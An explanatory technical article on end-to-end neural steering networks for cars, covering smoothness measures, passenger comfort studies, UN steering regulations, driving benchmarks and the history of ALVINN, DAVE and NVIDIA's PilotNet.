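# Smooth and verifiable driving by learned policies: end-to-end steering networks and the difficulty of certifying them

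## Why driving calls for smooth and checkable behaviour

A driving policy is the rule that maps what a vehicle senses to what it does. Engineers can write this rule by hand, or a computer can derive it from data, in which case it is called a learned policy. The conventional design uses separate modules, for instance one that finds lanes and other vehicles, one that plans a path and one that turns the path into commands. An end-to-end steering network replaces these modules with one neural network that takes camera images and outputs a steering command or a path.

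A vehicle steered by an end-to-end network carries passengers and shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. These people need it to move smoothly, and someone needs to be able to check how it will behave. The words "smooth" and "safe", which developers readily apply to learned drivers, each cover several different claims, and evidence for one claim may do little to support another.

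### One car on one bend

A car enters a left-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The most common way to train a network to steer through such a bend is behavioural cloning, which means copying recorded human or expert driving. The recordings pair each camera image with the steering angle the driver held at that moment. Training then adjusts the network to minimise the average of ℓ(π(s), a), where s is what the car sensed, a is what the expert did, π(s) is the network's output and ℓ measures the distance between π(s) and a.

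Reinforcement learning instead lets a policy improve by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward such as the distance driven without a human taking over. Because the trials include unsafe actions, almost all the driving research that used it had been done in simulation when Chen, Wu and colleagues surveyed the field in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023).

Suppose the cloned network steers slightly too little, as if the bend had a radius of 220 metres. On a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, the front wheels are then off by about 0.07 degrees. An open-loop evaluation scores the network's outputs on recorded data. The error stays at 0.07 degrees in every frame because each image comes from the human's drive, with the car in the middle of the lane. In closed loop, the outputs move the car, and if nothing corrects the error, the car is 9 centimetres too far out after one second,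 36 after two and 82 after three.

Once the car has drifted off the human driver's path, the camera views the road from a position the human never occupied, and the training images include no examples of how to get back. This is called distribution shift, where the policy meets situations unlike its training data, often because of its own errors. Developers counter it by adding images shifted sideways, by disturbing the human's steering during recording so that the data include recoveries, or by having an expert supply the right command while the network drives.

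A good open-loop score is an imperfect guide to how well a model drives. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Codevilla and colleagues tested 45 driving models both on recorded data and by letting them drive. Mean squared error on the recorded data, a very common measure, correlated only weakly with the models' success rate when they drove (r = 0.39). Mean absolute error and two other measures had correlations above 0.6, which still leaves much of the difference in success rate unexplained.

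### Two meanings of "smooth"

Ride smoothness is how gently the vehicle's motion and commands change over time. On the example bend, the car needs a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared (speed squared divided by radius). If the steering builds that up over two seconds, the jerk, or rate of change of acceleration, is 1 metre per second cubed, compared with 8 metres per second cubed if it takes a quarter of a second. The car ends up on the same curve at the same steering angle either way, but the quicker build-up makes the ride less smooth.

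Function smoothness is how little the policy's output changes when its input changes a little, and time does not enter into it. Take any two images x and y, and compare the commands f(x) and f(y) that the policy f gives for them. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

holds for every pair of inputs. Here |x − y| is a distance between images, for example the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. If L is 0.2 degrees per unit of image distance, and two successive frames lie 3 units apart, the steering command cannot move by more than 0.6 degrees between them. A small L therefore keeps the steering nearly still between two similar frames.

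The inequality limits changes in steering only to the extent that the frames are similar. When low sun breaks through trees, the image changes a great deal while the road stays the same, so the inequality permits a large swing of the wheel. But a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few dozen pixels, so a very small L would rule out a prompt swerve.

Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) found some experimental support for such a trade-off in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*. They trained policies under a cap on L and tested them on a standard control benchmark and a model of a wheeled robot. The policies that withstood disturbed measurements better performed worse when nothing was disturbed. Al Makdah and colleagues also warn that a guarantee about a controller's inputs and outputs may not carry over to the closed loop, where each output changes the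 next input. Their closed-loop guarantees also depend on assumptions about the controlled system, including that its response to small changes is bounded and that some Lipschitz policy can stabilise it.

Smoothness alone does not keep a car in its lane. A constant steering command is perfectly smooth in both senses, since its Lipschitz constant is zero and it produces no jerk at constant speed. But if a car enters the bend from a straight road and keeps its wheels straight, it starts to cross the edge of its lane after about 0.9 seconds (for a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane), and after two seconds it is 4 metres off course.

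### What passengers feel

Drivers rarely get motion sick, as *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* notes, but automation turns drivers into passengers. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity* reports that 46% of 4,479 people surveyed online in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had experienced motion sickness at least once in the previous five years.

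The frequency of the motion matters as much as its strength. Older research on seasickness found that people suffer most from motion that repeats about once every six seconds. *Joint research on motion sickness essential for autonomous vehicle acceptance* (2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that a study with about 200 participants found this broadly, though not exactly, true of horizontal accelerations in a car. If a learned steering policy makes a car weave 30 centimetres to either side of its line every six seconds, the peak jerk is only about 0.3 metres per second cubed. The car would therefore count as gentle if judged by jerk alone, although it sways at close to the worst frequency for motion sickness.

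*Optimal Trajectory Planning for Mitigated Motion Sickness* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a gentler drive reduces motion sickness. Sixteen people each rode twice in a moving simulator, at least a week apart, over the same 16.7 kilometres of very curvy road. A planner that traded a standard sickness measure against travel time produced the gentle drive, and a commercial driver model on an aggressive setting produced the other. The participants answered quiz questions on a tablet and could not see the road. A ride ended early if the passenger reported the onset of nausea, which happened to seven people in the aggressive drive and one in the gentle drive. Average sickness at the end was 65% lower in the gentle drive, and all 16 people felt better in it.

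The smoother drive took 45 minutes instead of 30, so part of the benefit came from going slower. The simulator also reproduced motion poorly below 0.2 cycles per second, a range that includes the six-second rhythm. The experiment is good evidence that driving style matters, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is on a real road.

A road trial provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Xie, Hu and He (2026), in *Design and Validation of a Driver Guidance System to Alleviate Passenger Motion Sickness*, had 16 driver-passenger pairs complete a 30-minute urban route with and without a screen that coached the driver towards lower accelerations. Passengers were less likely to report even mild sickness with the screen on, but the total sickness dose calculated from the car's accelerations did not differ significantly. Xie and colleagues chose drivers with risky habits and passengers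 prone to motion sickness, so an ordinary pair might benefit less.

Immediate discomfort depends on motion differently from sickness. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) seated 23 people in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and had each of them rate 136 single pulses of motion. Discomfort rose with peak acceleration, as expected, but people rated the pulses with higher jerk as more comfortable, even though engineers often treat jerk as the main cause of discomfort. This may be because, at the same peak acceleration, a sharper push is over sooner. A sinusoidal pulse with peak acceleration A that lasts T seconds has a peak jerk of 2πA/T, so at a peak of 1.1 metres per second squared, doubling the jerk from 4 to 8 metres per second cubed shortens the pulse from 1.7 seconds to 0.9.

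*Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State*, by contrast, found that both acceleration and jerk correlated with comfort while a vehicle was speeding up. The two results do not strictly conflict, since the other came from isolated pulses in a simulator rather than a journey, but they make it unwise to equate low jerk with a comfortable ride. Comfort also depends on more than the policy. *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort in Car Passengers* (2025), in which three drivers took two cars over different routes, found that road type strongly affected the comfort measures and that driving style and vehicle dynamics amplified or damped them.

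Passengers also care about what they expect the car to do next. For *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people over 60 after a 20-minute ride around Delft in a van that they believed was driving itself but that a hidden person drove. They wanted early, smooth braking, gradual lane changes, slower turns and plenty of distance from cyclists and other cars. Some were confused when the van gave way to pedestrians who had no right of way. The hidden drivers had instructions to drive gently throughout, so the study shows what people valued in a smooth ride but not how it compares with a rough one.

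### What people outside the car can read, and how long a driver has

Pedestrians judge an approaching car largely by how it moves. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, had 30 people make 1,080 crossing decisions on foot in a projected street. In one condition, a car six seconds away at 40 km/h immediately began braking gently, at 0.96 metres per second squared. In the matching condition, the car held its speed for 3.4 seconds and then braked at 2.34 metres per second squared. Across the conditions, when braking began early, people crossed earlier and judged more accurately whether the car was yielding. They also tended to assume that a slow car was yielding, whether or not it was.

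Early braking is not always quicker to understand. In a virtual-reality experiment by Fuest and colleagues, cited in *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), pedestrians preferred a car that began braking 25 metres away to one that began at 16 metres, but took longer to recognise what the early-braking car was doing. In their own field experiment with a real car, Lau and colleagues found that people trusted the car more, and thought it safer, when it combined a light signal with early rather than late yielding. All these experiments varied braking but not steering.

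When a human supervises the car, smooth errors also leave more time to step in. On the example bend, the network that steers 10% too little takes about three seconds to bring the car to the edge of its lane. A network that suddenly straightens the wheels takes 0.9 seconds, and the supervisor has to notice, decide and turn the wheel within that time. However, the slow error is easier to miss, so the supervisor may not use the extra time.

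### Testing, verification and certification

A smooth ride is weak evidence about the risk of a crash that happens once in many thousands of journeys. Such a crash does severe harm, often to people who never agreed to share the road with an experiment. Someone then has to establish who is liable. In a modular system, investigators can often trace a failure to its source, such as an object that the perception module missed. Tampuu and colleagues point out that a single network leaves few intermediate outputs to inspect, although Chen and colleagues add that some later end-to-end systems keep readable intermediate steps and train them all together.

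Three kinds of checking have similar names. Testing means running the policy on a finite number of cases and recording what happens. If the car takes the bend a thousand times without leaving its lane, that is evidence about how it handles this bend in the weather and light of those runs. The result may not hold on other bends or in other conditions. Tampuu and colleagues report that a change in lighting alone could make DAVE-2, an early steering network from the chip maker NVIDIA, fail. They also say that it would take billions of miles of driving to show statistically that an automated car is safe.

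Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system behaves as required on every input in a stated set. A specification defines both the set and the required behaviour precisely. For the bend, it might require the steering command to stay between 0.6 and 0.9 degrees to the left for every image that differs from the original only in brightness, and by at most 10%. A proof of this would cover infinitely many images, which no test can do, but it would not cover rain or the next frame, after the car has moved.

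In certification, an authority or assessor approves a vehicle or system under the applicable standards and laws. The assessor may consider test results, proofs and documents about the manufacturer's processes. Approval is a decision about acceptable risk that can be sound without a mathematical proof, and a proof alone does not give anyone the right to put a car on the road.

Verification is difficult from the first step because a network trained on examples comes with no written specification. A programmer who writes a lane-keeping function starts from a requirement, and a checker can test the code against it. Behavioural cloning starts from recordings, which show what one driver did at each moment but not which other actions would have been just as good. The training objective does not supply a specification either, since the average error can be low even when the error on a particular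 image is large.

Writing the specification afterwards is hard too. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls into the road. On a residential street the car should slow down because a child may follow the ball, but on a motorway braking sharply may be more dangerous than hitting it. Even if engineers decided what the car should do in every such case, they would have to define each case in terms of the network's input, and nobody has a precise definition, in pixel values, of "every image in which a child is about to step out". Verifiers can write down only narrower specifications, like the brightness statement above.

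## How smoothness is measured and limited

Ride smoothness is easier to measure than good judgement about a child near the road, because sensors can record a car's motion and steering commands directly. But engineers have no single agreed measure. Some measures describe how the car moves, some describe the commands the policy sends, and others compare the paths the policy plans from one moment to the next, so the same drive can score well on one measure and badly on another.

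### Lateral acceleration and jerk

The sideways, or lateral, acceleration of a car at speed v on a curve of radius r is v²/r. The steering angle determines r through the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel on the car's centre line. Innocenti, Lindén and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance*, used this model to convert the steering angles in Volvo's recordings into curvature (1/r), so that their network would not depend on the dimensions of one car. If L is the wheelbase, or distance between the axles, and δ is a small front-wheel angle in radians, then r is about L/δ and

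a ≈ v²δ / L.

Suppose a network is steering a car with a 3-metre wheelbase along a straight motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and it turns the front wheels by half a degree (0.0087 radians) in 0.1 seconds. The lateral acceleration reaches 25² × 0.0087 / 3, or about 1.8 metres per second squared, and the jerk is about 18 metres per second cubed. At 10 metres per second, the same steering change produces only about 0.3 metres per second squared and a jerk of about 3 metres per second cubed, because both grow with the square of the speed.

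A real car responds more gradually because the steering motor takes time to reach the commanded angle, a tyre has to roll some distance before it develops its full sideways force, and the body needs time to turn and to lean on its suspension. If these delays act like a simple lag of 0.2 seconds, the peak jerk falls from 18 to about 7 metres per second cubed. The lag does not reduce the final acceleration if the wheels stay turned, although most cars turn somewhat less sharply at speed than the bicycle model predicts.

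Lateral acceleration depends mostly on the road and the speed. Any car that follows a bend with a 200-metre radius at 20 metres per second has a lateral acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, however well its policy steers. The measured value also depends on how the sensor is mounted. If the car's body leans by 3 degrees, an accelerometer fixed to it measures about 0.5 metres per second squared of gravity.

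Jerk is zero in a steady turn, so it is more informative about the steering, but it is harder to measure. An error of 0.05 metres per second squared between two readings taken 0.01 seconds apart looks like a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed. Engineers therefore filter the signal, and the peak they report depends partly on the filter they choose. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, a 2021 amendment to the UN's steering regulation dealt with such problems by requiring at least 100 readings a second in dynamic tests and a record of where on the car the tester measured the acceleration.

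### Limits in UN regulations

Three UN regulations apply to automated steering in Europe. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists Regulation 79 under steering equipment, Regulation 157 under systems that replace the driver's control, and Regulation 171 under systems that assist the driver. Regulation 157, as reproduced by the industry information service MarkLines, covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Its original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. A steering network falls under Regulation 171 if the driver must keep supervising it. The limits apply to the system as fitted to the vehicle, whether a neural network or hand-written code computes the steering.

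The original text of Regulation 171, which EUR-Lex published in 2024, contains two numbers for sideways motion, the first of which concerns lateral acceleration. The manufacturer declares a value of at most 3 metres per second squared for cars and vans, or 2.5 for heavier vehicles, and the system must not unintentionally cross a lane marking at accelerations up to that value. This mainly requires the system to be able to hold its lane in bends that need the declared acceleration. On a bend with a 200-metre radius, a car reaches 3 metres per second squared at 88 km/h. The system must also be able to slow down for sharper curves.

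The 01 series of amendments (Official Journal of the European Union, September 2025) keeps these values and adds tolerances. A car with a declared value of 2 metres per second squared may reach 2.3, or 2.8 for up to two seconds. A car with a declared value of 3 may reach 3.3 for up to two seconds.

The second number is the limit on lateral jerk, whose moving average over half a second must not exceed 5 metres per second cubed. This average equals the change in lateral acceleration over the half second divided by 0.5, so lateral acceleration may not change by more than 2.5 metres per second squared between any two moments half a second apart. The motorway flick has a peak jerk of 18 but changes the acceleration by only 1.8, so its average jerk is 3.6 and it passes.

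A car that shakes rapidly from side to side can also meet the jerk limit. If it sways twice a second, its lateral acceleration returns to the same value every half second, so its average jerk over any half second is zero. This assumes that the tester averages leftward and rightward jerk with opposite signs, as the wording suggests. If the acceleration reaches 1.8 metres per second squared to each side, the peak jerk is about 23 metres per second cubed. The car would probably still fail, because the regulation separately requires a stable position in the lane.

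The two limits also do little to guarantee that a supervising driver has time to react. If a fault steers a 1.8-metre-wide car out of the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with the jerk held at 5 metres per second cubed until the acceleration reaches 3 metres per second squared, the car reaches the edge of the lane after about one second. Under the amended text, manufacturers of systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel may not assume a reaction time below one second unless they can show that other strategies keep the car controllable. Protection against such a fault has to come from the regulation's other requirements, including staying in the lane and keeping the system's actions controllable even when it fails.

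Regulation 171 sets no comparable number for braking and accelerating. It requires them to remain "manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic", with an exception for harder braking in an emergency. The limits may change again, since a UN working party has reviewed a proposed 02 series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Spread and whiteness of steering commands

Motion sensors record the combined effect of the policy, the car and the road, so researchers examine the policy's commands to assess it alone. The simplest measure is the spread of those commands, usually the standard deviation of the steering angle over a drive. Spread does not depend on the order of the angles, so the sequences 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 both have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, although the first turns the wheel once and the second shakes it. A winding road also produces a large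 spread, even when the driving is perfect.

Whiteness takes account of order by measuring how fast the commands change:

W = √[ (1/D) Σ (ΔPᵢ/Δt)² ]

Here ΔPᵢ is the change in steering angle from one decision to the next, Δt is the time between decisions, and D is the number of decisions. With commands 0.1 seconds apart, the first sequence has a whiteness of 4.5 degrees per second and the second has a whiteness of 10. Because the formula squares each change before averaging, one 10-degree jump counts as much as a hundred 1-degree changes.

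Whiteness depends on how often the network issues commands. If each command contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, whiteness is 14 degrees per second at ten commands a second and 42 at thirty. This affects the results in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022), which calculates whiteness at 0.1-second intervals for networks using a laser scanner and 0.033-second intervals for those using a camera. Whiteness also ignores speed, although the same steering movement causes about six times as much jerk at 25 metres per second as at 10.

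A command and its effect can differ greatly. In *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023) tested six steering networks in a Lexus on a narrow Estonian rally track that was not in the training data. The car drove at 80% of a human driver's speed, up to about 40 km/h, with a safety driver ready to take over. Each network's results come from three runs of about 20 minutes, after the team discarded the worst of four.

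The regression network outputs a single angle. The classification network chooses among 512 ranges of angles, and the mixture network outputs several likely angles and uses the most probable. The energy-based network scores 512 candidate angles and picks the best. Two variants of it had extra training intended to smooth the output.

| Network | Whiteness of commands (°/s) | Whiteness of actual wheel movement (°/s) | Interventions per run | Swerves towards side roads |
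|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 48.8 | 27.5 | 1.7 | 89% |
| Mixture | 35.5 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 33% |
| Classification | 210.6 | 45.8 | 3.0 | 44% |
| Energy-based | 165.8 | 32.1 | 2.3 | 44% |
| Energy-based, smoothed between frames | 111.3 | 41.0 | 3.3 | 66% |
| Energy-based, smoothed between angles | 56.8 | 36.1 | 4.7 | 39% |

The car's steering mechanism removed more than three quarters of the whiteness in the classification network's commands before they reached the wheels. The two smoothing methods cut the whiteness of the energy-based network's commands by a third and by two thirds, but the wheels moved no more smoothly than before because, according to Balesni and colleagues, the mechanism was already filtering out rapid changes. Their first method compared frames only 33 milliseconds apart, whereas the movement that reached the wheels seemed to come from slightly slower variation. Passengers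 may therefore not feel even a large reduction in the whiteness of the commands.

The table also shows that smoothness is only weakly related to good driving. The mixture network was the smoothest on both measures, yet the safety driver intervened about twice as often as with the regression network. The intervention counts vary too much to rank the networks with confidence, since one classification run had seven interventions and the other two had one each. The regression network, whose wheel movement was almost as smooth, drifted towards side roads far more often than the others. If some drivers in the training data go straight on and others turn off, the angle that minimises the average error can lie between the two, and a network can steer towards it quite smoothly.

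Whiteness may be more useful for spotting poor networks before a road test. Tampuu and colleagues compared 17 test drives with the same networks' outputs on recorded human driving. The whiteness of those outputs had a correlation of −0.72 with the distance driven per intervention, so jerkier networks tended to need more frequent interventions. Average steering error predicted that distance about equally well, with a correlation of −0.76. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that a network that reacts differently to nearly identical images may be uncertain about the situation.

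The 17 drives were not independent because several used the same network. In some, the camera's colour channels were in the wrong order or the laser scanner had moved since training, so the correlation may partly reflect the difference between sound and faulty inputs. Tampuu and colleagues also warn that a network with a constant output would have perfect whiteness, so they recommend using the measure together with steering error.

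### Turning jerk into a comfort score

NVIDIA reported comfort as a single number for PilotNet, the system it developed from DAVE-2. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, define a score that can be written as

comfort = 100 − k √[ average of (da/dt)² ]

where a is the lateral acceleration and k sets the scale. The square root is the root mean square (RMS) of the lateral jerk. Constant acceleration scores 100. Human drivers typically score about 80, and PilotNet had similar scores in simulation. Bojarski and colleagues call the scale somewhat arbitrary, and without k a score of 80 cannot be converted into metres per second cubed. It does support comparisons, since halving the RMS jerk would raise a score from 80 to 90.

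The score drops whenever the car enters a curve, even if the car stays perfectly centred. Suppose a car enters and leaves each bend gently, with a jerk of 1 metre per second cubed for two seconds each time. The RMS jerk is 0.26 with one bend a minute and 0.71 with one every eight seconds. The winding road nearly triples the deduction, even though the car takes every bend equally well. A comparison between PilotNet and a human is therefore fair only if both drive the same road at the same speed.

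Innocenti and colleagues used a penalty that rises slowly up to a threshold and steeply beyond it. For a lateral acceleration or jerk x and a threshold g, the penalty is

x²/g² when x is below g, and (5/6 + x²/6g²)⁶ when x is at or above g.

The penalty uses a g of 1.8 (metres per second squared for acceleration, metres per second cubed for jerk), based on studies of highways in Canada and China. A penalty of 1 marks the edge of comfort. The 200-metre bend at 20 metres per second scores 1.3 for acceleration, so even ordinary cornering can count as slightly uncomfortable. A jerk of 5 metres per second cubed, the figure in Regulation 171, scores about 90, and the motorway flick, with a jerk of 18, scores nearly 29 million. The average penalty over a drive therefore mostly reflects its worst moment, even if that moment is a spike from sensor noise.

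### Consistency between successive plans

Many newer end-to-end networks output a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller steers the car along it. The network replaces the path several times a second. If one path passes to the left of a parked van and the next passes to the right, the car may waver even though each path is smooth.

*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called trajectory prediction consistency. It is the distance between the current and previous plans, calculated in the same coordinates over the period that both cover, and lower is better. MomAD, the method introduced in the same paper, averaged 0.54 metres on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. The figure was 0.30 metres for plans one second ahead and 0.78 metres for plans three seconds ahead.

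The published formula is

TPC = (1/N_T) √[ Σ (T_t − T_{t−1})² · M ]

where T_t and T_{t−1} are the current and previous plans, M selects the period they share and N_T is the number of recorded trajectories. Read literally, it divides by N_T outside the square root, so the score would shrink as the dataset grew. With roughly 6,000 validation frames, a result of 0.54 metres would imply typical gaps of about 40 metres between successive plans. The reported figures presumably come from an average over individual trajectories, and anyone comparing scores between papers should check that both used the same calculation.

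Most nuScenes scenes are nearly straight, which leaves little room for successive plans to differ, so Song and colleagues also built a test set of 17 turning scenes. The measure also treats every change of plan as a fault, so a policy that rightly abandons its plan at once when a pedestrian steps out will score worse than one that keeps heading for the pedestrian.

### Comfort in driving benchmarks

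Benchmarks usually reduce comfort to a set of thresholds. nuPlan, which tests planners on scenarios from recorded city driving, counts a drive as comfortable only if each of several quantities stays within its limit throughout. Lateral acceleration may not exceed 4.89 metres per second squared, and total jerk may not exceed 8.37 metres per second cubed. Forward acceleration must stay between −4.05 and 2.40 metres per second squared. There are also limits on forward jerk and on how fast the car rotates.

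These limits are loose. On a 200-metre bend, nuPlan's lateral acceleration limit allows 113 km/h, compared with 88 km/h at the highest value a manufacturer may declare under Regulation 171. A car that weaves 30 centimetres to either side every six seconds, close to the frequency most likely to cause motion sickness, stays far below every threshold.

Pass-or-fail limits on a single plan also miss disagreement between plans. The second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded scenes, therefore includes a measure called extended comfort. It compares plans from two successive moments and fails them if their accelerations, jerks or rates of rotation differ too much. This resembles trajectory prediction consistency, but it compares planned motion rather than planned positions. In Bench2Drive, the policy instead drives 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The comfort score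 therefore reflects motion the policy caused, although the simulator's model of the car determines how much of the jitter in the commands reaches the wheels.

A policy can score better on all these measures by failing to swerve. Suppose a car has 1.5 seconds to move 1.5 metres sideways around a pedestrian and straighten out. With jerk of magnitude J that switches direction at the best moments, a car can move sideways by at most JT³/32 in time T. The swerve therefore needs a jerk of at least 14 metres per second cubed, which exceeds the limit of 8.37 in nuPlan's comfort test. At that limit the car would move only 0.9 metres. A policy that fails to detect the pedestrian and drives straight on at constant speed has no jerk and passes, so a comfort score means little without the collision score.

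## What networks that steer from camera images showed

Researchers have trained neural networks to steer from camera images since the late 1980s. They described the early networks and their failures in unusual detail, so readers can judge how much a result such as "98% autonomous" establishes.

### ALVINN and DAVE

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a smaller image from a laser range finder, and one number indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. Each of its 45 direction outputs stood for one possible turn, from sharp left to sharp right.

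Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images, because collecting real ones for every condition was impractical. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing program had recently driven the same course twice as fast, but Pomerleau's colleagues had spent many months programming and tuning it to reach that level, while the network had trained for half an hour.

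Pomerleau already warned that a network needs examples of recovering from mistakes as well as examples of accurate driving. The later version of ALVINN, described in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned by copying a human driver on real roads. Software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres further left or right, and corrected the steering direction for each. After about five minutes of human driving, the network could steer by itself, even on parts of the road it had not seen. It reached 20 miles per hour (32 km/h), the van's top speed. According to the entry *15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* in VisionBib, an online bibliography, ALVINN later drove on highways at 55 miles per hour in light traffic. Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road.

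This version also made use of function smoothness. If only the output for the correct direction may be active, a slight shift of the road in the image has to turn one output fully off and its neighbour fully on. Pomerleau instead trained the outputs to form a hill around the correct direction:

xᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/10)

Here xᵢ is the target for output i, and dᵢ is that output's distance from the correct direction, counted in outputs. When the correct direction moves by one output, no target changes by more than about 0.27. Similar images therefore need only slightly different outputs, and Pomerleau argued that this made the task easier to learn.

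In 2003, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a six-month project called DAVE, in which a network steered a 50-centimetre radio-controlled truck around obstacles. LeCun, Muller and colleagues, in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, trained the network on 95,000 pairs of images from two forward-facing cameras. On 32,000 other pairs, the network's choice of left, right or straight on differed from the human driver's 35.8% of the time. LeCun and colleagues argued that this figure overstated the network's mistakes, because it counted turning slightly early or late as an error, and passing an obstacle on either side may be fine. They concluded from a plot of 8,000 frames that the truck would have avoided all but very few obstacles.

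But recorded frames could not show how the truck would drive. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), which two members of the DAVE team co-wrote, reports that the truck averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. At its typical speed of 2 metres per second, that is about one crash every ten seconds.

The DAVE team deliberately gave the network only the current pair of images, because from several successive frames it could have inferred how fast the truck was already turning. People hold the steering steady for long periods, so a network that repeated the current rate of turn would have predicted the recorded steering very well. According to LeCun and colleagues, the same network would have driven in circles when steering the truck itself.

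### How DAVE-2 learned to steer

DAVE-2 applied the same approach to full-size cars on public roads. NVIDIA's team recorded the human driver's steering along with video from three cameras behind the windscreen. Like the network trained on Volvo's recordings, DAVE-2 learned to predict curvature (1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres) rather than a steering angle. The radius becomes infinite on a straight road, but 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive). For the left-hand bend in the earlier example, with a radius of 200 metres, the label is −0.005.

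The team kept only the recordings in which the driver stayed in a lane, and sampled them at ten frames per second. They also included a higher proportion of bends, because a network trained mostly on straight roads tends to steer straight.

The left and right cameras supplied views from a car to one side of its true position. Software produced further shifts, as well as rotations, by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings, but Bojarski and colleagues did not consider this a big problem for training. The new label for each altered image was the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction in two seconds.

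The choice of two seconds affects how gently the network corrects an error. Moving a car half a metre sideways and straightening it in that time requires a sideways acceleration of at least 0.5 metres per second squared, first one way and then the other. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has the same sideways acceleration in a bend with a radius of 800 metres. Allowing one second would quadruple the acceleration, while allowing more than two would make the ride gentler but leave the car off-centre for longer.

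Before NVIDIA's team had a car they could control by computer, they tested a network on a small wheeled robot, which drifted off its path after a few tens of metres. They suspected that the network had learned to recover from being in the wrong place but not from pointing in the wrong direction. After they added rotated images to the training data, the robot stayed on the path.

DAVE-2's network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A fixed first layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers detect local patterns such as edges, and three fully connected layers combine these into a single value of 1/r. Because training adjusts the layers together, there is no clean boundary between those that detect the road and those that steer. Training used about 72 hours of driving data and minimised the mean squared error between the network's output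 and the label. In the car, the network used only the centre camera and issued 30 commands a second.

### What 98% autonomy meant

NVIDIA's team first tested each network in a simulator built on about three hours of recorded driving. The simulator altered each recorded frame to show the view from wherever the network's steering would have taken the car. When the car was more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, which gives

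autonomy = (1 − 6 × number of interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100%.

Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore count as 90% autonomy, which seems high for a car that needs correcting once a minute. The one-metre threshold is also generous. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane reaches the marking when it is 0.85 metres off-centre, so it is 15 centimetres over the line when the simulator intervenes.

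In road tests, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each intervention took six seconds, the safety driver took over about once every five minutes.

The car also drove 10 miles (16 km) on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without an intervention. This was encouraging but weak evidence. Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that early versions of the system averaged about 10 km between interventions on that road. If interventions occur at random, a car with that average has about a one-in-five chance of driving 16 km without one.

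Once the autonomy percentage is close to 100, it also barely changes when the car improves a lot. At 100 km/h, one six-second intervention every 10 km gives 98.3% autonomy. One every 500 km gives 99.97%, although the car needs help fifty times less often.

Bojarski and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by calling for a more robust network, methods to verify its robustness and better ways to visualise what happens inside it.

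### Which parts of the image controlled the steering

The team made progress on visualisation first. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to compute saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Each convolutional layer produces several maps of where it found particular patterns. The method averages the maps within each layer, enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the previous layer's average, and multiplies the two. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input image, so a region stands out only if it produced strong activity in every layer.

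The highlighted regions usually made sense to a person. They included lane markings, the lower parts of parked cars and the edge of the grass on an unmarked road, but not the lines of a pedestrian crossing. They also included a partly hidden construction vehicle, a type the team believed was absent from the training data.

A plausible map could still be wrong about what controls the steering, so the team tested it on 200 images. They moved only the highlighted regions sideways and recorded how the steering changed. The median change was nearly as large as when they moved the whole image, whereas moving only the background had much less effect.

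This is good evidence that the method usually finds the right part of an image. The evidence is less precise about individual objects, because the team had enlarged each highlighted region by 30 pixels. The input to early PilotNet networks was only about 65 pixels high, so that margin can include much of the surrounding road. A median over 200 images also gives little information about rare scenes in which the network relies on something irrelevant.

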